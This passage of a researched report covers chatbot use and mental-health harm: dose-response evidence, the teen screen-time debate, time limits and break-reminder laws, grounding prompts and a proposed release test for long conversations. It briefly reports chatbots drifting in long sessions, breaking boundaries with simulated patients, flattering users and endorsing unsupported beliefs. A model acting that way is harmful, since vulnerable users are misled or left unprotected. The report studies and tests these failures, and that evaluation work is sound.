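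Li and colleagues warn that badly designed subgroup analyses can produce unreliable findings. If use affects nobody and researchers test 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to be affected. Researchers should therefore name a few groups in advance, such as teenagers or people with previous psychosis, and recruit enough people from each. Even with two equally large groups, detecting a difference between their effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If a group makes up only 3% of users, a sample drawn from all users would have to be far larger still.

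### What a gradient adds to a causal argument

*The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 lecture by the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, proposed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. One was a "biological gradient", meaning that more exposure goes with more disease. Hill's main example was smoking. Among British doctors, annual deaths from lung cancer per 1,000 were 0.07 in non-smokers, 0.57 in those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15 to 24 and 2.27 at 25 or more.

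This pattern is harder to attribute to a confounder than a simple difference between smokers and non-smokers. The confounder would have to be closely linked to the number of cigarettes as well as to smoking itself, and Hill thought that such a factor should be easy to detect. With chatbots, loneliness, insomnia and distress are obvious candidates. Each could increase steadily with hours of use, because each gives people a reason to keep talking.

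*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) concludes that dose-response gradients may be weaker evidence of causation than many people think, because confounding can easily produce them. In the invented example below, the risk of harm is 2% for people with low loneliness, 6% for those with medium and 10% for those with high, however much they use a chatbot.

| Chatbot use | Low loneliness | Medium loneliness | High loneliness | Harmed |
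|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 80% | 15% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Moderate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 5.2% |
| Heavy | 10% | 30% | 60% | 8.0% |

Harm can rise steadily with use even when use has no effect, if a confounder also increases with use. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, lets reviewers raise their confidence in observational studies by one level when they find a dose-response gradient. For chatbot studies, that upgrade is hard to justify unless the researchers have dealt with such confounders.

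The absence of a gradient does not prove safety either. If harm started only above three hours a day, a trial comparing 5, 10 and 20 minutes would find a flat line. A plateau can also hide an effect if even the lowest dose produces it. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites research on inhaled steroids for asthma, a treatment presumed to work, that found no relation between dose and lung function. Hill wrote that a higher death rate in light smokers than in heavy ones would have weakened his argument but not necessarily destroyed it. The US survey by Perlis and colleagues found a slight dip of this kind in depression scores among the most frequent users.

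Hill thought the strongest support could come from changing the exposure and seeing whether the outcome changed. Zhao and colleagues did this in a trial that asked people to give up AI assistants, and their results also show a gradient. The two-week group reported more social interactions per day than the one-day group, and the difference grew by 0.014 SD with each day of the trial. Random assignment makes earlier loneliness an unlikely explanation, though participants' expectations may have influenced their answers.

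### The dispute over teenagers and screens

Researchers have argued for more than a decade over a similar curve, with hours of screen time or social media use as the exposure and adolescents' well-being as the outcome. Much of the early evidence came from large surveys. Analysts could choose among many questions about screens, measures of well-being and control variables, and the samples were so large that even tiny associations were statistically significant.

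In *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis, the psychologist Amy Orben ran a wide range of defensible analyses and reported all the results, a method called specification curve analysis. Across three datasets with 355,358 participants in total, more use of digital technology went with lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. She concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify a change of policy.

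According to the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, the most negative correlations, between −0.15 and 0.01, came from questions that asked teenagers to recall how much they used technology. Different measures of use also agreed poorly with each other. People who feel low may remember their use differently, so part of the apparent effect could come from the questionnaire. Chatbot researchers can avoid this problem by using logs when they can obtain them.

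A correlation can also be small because the relationship is curved. If both non-users and heavy users do worse than moderate users, a straight line through the data may be almost flat. HealthDay's *Moderate social media use tied to the best well-being outcomes in teens* (2026) describes a study by Ben Singh and colleagues that followed 100,991 Australian students for three years and found this U-shaped pattern. In grades 7 to 9, the odds of low well-being were 3.13 times as high for girls with the highest use as for girls with moderate use. For boys, the same comparison gave an odds ratio of 2.25. If 10% of the girls with moderate use had low well-being, an odds ratio of 3.13 would mean that about 26% of those with the highest use did.

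Adelaide University's *Social media sweet spot for Aussie teens* gives moderate use in this study as up to 12.5 hours a week. But the best amount varied with age and sex, according to Scimex's *Is social media bad for teen mental health?*. Non-users had the highest well-being among the youngest girls but did worse than heavy users among boys in the last three years of school, so a single recommended number of hours would have been wrong for both groups.

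The left-hand side of the U is harder to interpret. A 17-year-old who never uses social media may be isolated because he is offline, or offline because he has few friends to talk to. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* describes an argument that exposure may cause one part of such a curve while confounding produces another. If the same is true of chatbots, a finding that moderate users do best would not show that non-users should start.

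Researchers can reduce the risk of reverse causation by measuring use first and mental health later. Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, with young people aged 12 to 18 recruited through Australian schools in 2012. The Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters* reports that those who used social media for more than two hours a day had a 6-percentage-point higher risk of severe depressive symptoms a year later. If the link is causal, that is six extra cases for every 100 heavy users. The increase was largest at ages 12 and 13.

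These results may be consistent with Orben's, because a factor that explains very little of the variation across all teenagers can still matter for the heaviest users or the youngest. The studies also measured different things, since hours on social media are only part of all technology use, and the later ones are still observational. Experiments that randomly assigned people to take breaks from social media have had mixed results, and most were too short to show what a year of heavy use does to a 12-year-old.

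## Time limits, break reminders and release tests

Companies and lawmakers have set limits on chatbot use without waiting for a dose-response curve. Some limits end the conversation, while others only trigger a reminder. They are based on different measures, such as turns, hours of continuous use or hours per day, so they affect different users.

### Microsoft's five-turn cap

In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five turns per session and 50 per day because very long sessions could confuse the model. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, users had to start a new topic after the fifth turn, and Bing cleared the context. The session cap therefore limited drift, and the daily cap limited total use.

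Bing's five-turn cap was based on usage data rather than on when the model failed. Most users found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Search Engine Journal reported that the problems arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, so the cap was well below that length.

Users soon asked for longer chats. Within a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* explained that "a handful of cases" had prompted the cap, and that internal testing would not typically have found such long sessions. Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, which it said would cover most people's normal use (Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). It justified this increase by demand rather than by a failure rate at six turns. By 25 March the limits were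 20 and 200 (Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023)).

### Reminders in ChatGPT and limits at Character.AI

In August 2025, OpenAI took a milder measure, adding a pop-up to long ChatGPT sessions to ask users whether it is "a good time for a break". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) does not specify how long a session must last before the pop-up appears. Users can click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful", but neither response shows whether they stopped. The reminder doesn't change the conversation's context, so it can't reduce drift if the user continues.

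Character.AI went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would limit open-ended chats for users under 18 to two hours a day at first and end them by 25 November. The two-hour limit was a step towards the ban, and the company did not present it as a safe level of use.

### Reminders and limits in law

New York State Senate's *Section 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires companion chatbots to tell all users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. It does not require the chatbots to suggest a break. Alex Bores, a state lawmaker, argued that the notice interrupts the process of growing attached to an AI (Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). His argument supports interrupting people but does not justify the three-hour interval. A newer law, enacted in October 2026, bans certain chatbot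 behaviours with children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), which limits the intensity of exposure more than its length.

California's three-hour rule, which took effect in January 2026, covers only users the company knows are minors. The California Legislature's *SB 243* requires the notice to also remind them to take a break. In September 2026, the state passed a stricter law named after Adam Raine. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law limits children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day by default, though parents can change these limits. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

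The new law repeals the three-hour reminder for minors and requires memory between conversations to be off by default. It takes effect in January 2027, with most of the new duties starting in July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Companies will have to determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone.

A small change in the bill's wording could affect how the one-hour limit works. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the June version limited the time spent on "a single conversation", so a child could have reset the count by opening a new chat. Xinhua describes the signed law as limiting continuous use, which a new chat would not interrupt.

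The committee's analysis cites a Stanford study in which one interaction with a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict. If one interaction is enough to have this effect, the study supports limiting flattery, but it gives no reason to set a time limit at one hour rather than two.

China's rules for chatbots that offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. For every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users to watch their time on the service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the reminder as applying only when a user shows signs of dependence, but the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) has no such condition. The draft rules were stronger and would have required providers to remind users to take a break (Caixin Global's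 *China proposes limits on AI companion apps to curb addiction* (2025)).

The Chinese rules don't explain the choice of two hours. In 2023, China's internet regulator proposed the same figure as a daily maximum for children's smartphone use (Li, 2023, *Why does China want kids to spend less time on their phones?*). But a daily limit on children's phone use doesn't show when an adult needs a reminder to take a break from a chatbot.

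| Rule | What it counts | What happens at the limit | What resets the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | 5 turns per session, 50 per day | The session ends and Bing clears the context | A new session, or a new day for the daily cap |
| ChatGPT, since August 2025 | Length of session, with no published threshold | A pop-up suggests a break | Not stated |
| New York | Three hours of continuing use | A notice that the chatbot is not human | A pause of unstated length |
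| California, since January 2026 | Three hours of continuing use by a known minor | A break reminder and a notice that the chatbot is not human | A pause of unstated length |
| California, from July 2027 | One hour of continuous use and two hours a day by a minor | Use stops unless a parent has changed the setting | A pause for the hourly limit, a new day for the daily one |
| China, since July 2026 | Two hours of continuous use | A reminder about time spent | A pause of unstated length |

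Rules about continuous use can miss very heavy users. Someone who chats in three sessions of two hours and 50 minutes, with a meal break between sessions, spends eight and a half hours with the chatbot. If each break counts as the end of an interaction, that person never sees New York's three-hour notice.

The reminders also come late in a conversation. At the average pace in the one-thread field experiment, one hour is about 55 turns, two hours 110 and three hours 160. But GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app lost its early advantage over the API version after turn 15, and in Cheng and colleagues' tests with simulated patients, chatbots first broke a boundary before turn 10 on average. Hours are a better measure than turns for lost sleep, but the time of day also matters, because a three-hour reminder appears at 2 a.m. if the session starts at 11 p.m.

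California's daily limit is the only number in these laws that restricts total use. It still allows 56 hours in four weeks, more than 20 times the average use in the trial by Fang and colleagues. No trial has shown whether that amount is safe for a teenager.

### Whether limits and reminders change behaviour

There is little evidence that break reminders reduce chatbot use. The nearest research is on phones. *Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports an eight-week field experiment with 71 people on a system that used machine learning to choose when to interrupt each user, explained its choice and adjusted to feedback. The laws set a fixed interval between reminders, which is easier to enforce but ignores when a person is likely to listen.

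Fixed limits have a discouraging precedent in China, which in 2019 restricted children to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. Their records did not identify which accounts belonged to children, so a fall among children could have gone unnoticed. Children may also have played on adults' accounts. Users could get around chatbot limits by using someone else's account or switching to another chatbot.

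A company could find out fairly cheaply whether its own reminder works by showing it to a random half of consenting users. The main outcomes should be how long people continue after the reminder is due, their total use over the next week and how they sleep. If people close the chat but return ten minutes later, the reminder has shortened sessions without reducing exposure.

### Ending a conversation with someone in distress

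A hard cap may reduce use more than a reminder does, but it can also end a conversation at the worst moment. Morrin and colleagues suspect that abrupt refusals can do harm, and compare them to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. They stress that their evidence comes from human care and does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. They suggest supervised experiments comparing different ways of ending a conversation.

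Until such experiments exist, a cautious design would warn users several minutes before the limit and postpone the cut-off if they mention suicide. The chatbot could use the extra time to connect them with someone who can help. California's new law already requires a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm to notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

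Some states use repeated warning signs, rather than time, to trigger an intervention. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that laws taking effect in 2027 in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require an escalation procedure for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires a further intervention if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has provided crisis resources. Warning signs are a closer measure of risk than elapsed time, because a person can show several in ten minutes or none in three hours.

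### Grounding and fresh contexts

Developers can also use length to trigger a change in the model's input without interrupting the user. One method, periodic grounding, adds prompts at intervals to bring the conversation back to reality. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested it in 2026 with nine simulated users (*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*). Each user had three 12-turn conversations, one with periodic grounding, one with a single safety instruction and one with neither. Judge models scored how far the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

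| Comparison | Difference in average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic grounding minus no intervention | −0.55 | −0.73 to −0.32 |
| Periodic grounding minus single instruction | −0.03 | −0.20 to 0.18 |

Grounding clearly helped in this small test. The p-value of 0.0078 implies that the score was lower for at least eight of the nine users. But the single instruction did about as well, so the pilot gives no evidence that repetition matters. Twelve turns may be too few for the instruction to lose its effect. A test at 100 or 300 turns would be more informative, because repeated prompts should work better there if the problem is that instructions fade.

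Liu and colleagues removed the intervention prompts before scoring, but a classifier could still identify the condition from the chatbot's style in 55.6% of cases, compared with 33.3% by chance. The judges may have picked up the same clues. The researchers present the result as lower automated scores on a synthetic test, not as evidence of a clinical benefit.

A fresh context, which Bing's cap imposed, is a stronger intervention. It should end drift but not accumulation, and it could even make a model less safe if the earlier conversation had helped the model recognise a crisis, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant in the study by Nicholls and colleagues.

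The model may need a short safety note after a reset. California's default of no memory for children could make this harder, because memory can carry warning signs as well as flattery into later chats, so developers need to test with memory both on and off.

### A release test

Developers could run such tests as part of the assessments that newer laws require. California will require developers to assess the risks of a new or substantially modified chatbot that children can use before releasing it. China already requires a safety assessment at launch and again when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. This assessment must cover how long people use the service, but the rules don't require testing replies at specific conversation lengths.

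The following specification fills that gap. Its thresholds are examples, and a company should choose its own with clinicians before it sees any results.

1. **Product.** Test the app that people will use, with its normal instructions and filters. Record the version and date.
2. **Outcomes.** Define a severe failure, such as giving instructions for suicide, and a missed warning, such as answering a hint of suicidal thoughts without addressing it.
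3. **Exposure levels.** Send the same test messages after 1, 10, 30, 100 and 300 earlier turns. Add a longer level if more than 1% of the product's conversations go beyond 300.
4. **Content.** Run every length with neutral histories and with risky ones, matched in tokens. Let the tested model write the earlier replies, and run a smaller set in which it continues another model's bad replies.
5. **Number of conversations.** Use 1,000 separate conversations of each type at each length, with one scored reply per conversation.
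6. **Memory.** Repeat the 10-turn and 100-turn tests with memory off, with memory on in a new account, and with memory on after 20 earlier sessions. A company can copy its own test accounts for this.
7. **Grading.** Have people check every reply that the judge model flags as a severe failure, and a random sample of the others at each length.
8. **Pass rule.** Write down the rule, and publish it if possible, before the test begins.

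A pass rule could set three limits, all of which the model must meet for each type of history and memory setting. The rate of severe failures must be below 1% at every length, with 95% confidence. The rate of missed warnings must be below 10% after one turn. After any longer history, that rate must be less than five percentage points higher than after one turn, also with 95% confidence.

The last part requires evidence that the increase is small. Finding no significant increase is not enough, because a small test rarely detects one. With 50 conversations per length, researchers would miss a doubling from 10% to 20% about 70% of the time. A large sample also makes a good model less likely to fail by chance. If a model's true rate of missed warnings were 10% at every length, it would fail a comparison of two lengths about 35% of the time with 300 conversations at each, but only about 2% of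 the time with 1,000.

The table shows invented results for risky histories with memory off. The upper limits for severe failures and for the increase are one-sided 95% limits.

| Earlier turns | Severe failures in 1,000 | Upper limit | Missed warnings (95% interval) | Upper limit of increase since turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30% | 8.0% (6.5–9.8%) | – |
| 10 | 1 | 0.47% | 8.3% (6.7–10.2%) | 2.3 points |
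| 30 | 2 | 0.63% | 9.0% (7.4–10.9%) | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 3 | 0.77% | 10.4% (8.7–12.4%) | 4.5 points |
| 300 | 6 | 1.18% | 14.1% (12.1–16.4%) | 8.4 points |

This model passes the test at up to 100 turns and fails at 300. Its rate of severe failures across all five lengths is only 0.24%, so reporting just the average would hide the failure at 300. The company could retrain the model, or it could start a fresh context after 100 turns and carry over a safety note. If it chose the reset, it would have to repeat the test just afterward, with a warning sign in the part of the conversation that the model can no longer see. A cap chosen this way would at least be based on measured failures. A company could also base the cap on the lower limit of the benchmark dose.

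Testing both types of history at all five lengths takes 10,000 scored replies. At 300 tokens per turn, the model would process about 265 million tokens to write them, plus the tokens needed to create the histories. That is a modest amount for a company with millions of users.

Passing a release test covers only the replies the company tested, so the company has to keep monitoring conversations after release. A random sample would contain too few long ones. If 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, as on Bing, a sample of 10,000 would include only about 100 that long. The company should sample each range of lengths separately, for example 1,000 conversations a month from each. It should also decide in advance what failure rate would lead it to restrict or withdraw the model, and repeat the release test whenever the model, its instructions or its memory system changes.

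To detect changes in users, the company also needs to regularly survey consenting users at all levels of use and give families and doctors a way to report harm.

### Checking a claim of safety in long conversations

A reader can use these questions to judge a company's or researcher's claim that a model is safe in long conversations.

1. **How long were the conversations?** Look for turns and tokens, and check whether "40 messages" means 20 turns.
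2. **How many conversations were there at each length?** No failures in 20 conversations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%.
3. **Are there separate results for each length?** One average can hide a decline at the end.
4. **Did the same test message follow every length?** If the messages became more serious, the result does not isolate length.
5. **Who wrote the earlier replies?** A model may do well after its own replies and badly after another model's.
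6. **Was it the app or the API, and was memory on?** A result for one setting may not apply to another.
7. **Did people check the judge model on long conversations as well as short ones?** The judge's accuracy may change with length.
8. **Does an improvement come with the original rate?** A figure such as "50% better" means little without it.
9. **Did the researchers set the pass rule before they saw the results?** A threshold chosen afterwards can turn almost any result into a pass.
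10. **Is the tested version still in use?** An update can change how a model responds to length.
11. **Does the claim concern replies or people?** A test of replies can support a claim about the model's behaviour, but not a claim that months of use are harmless.
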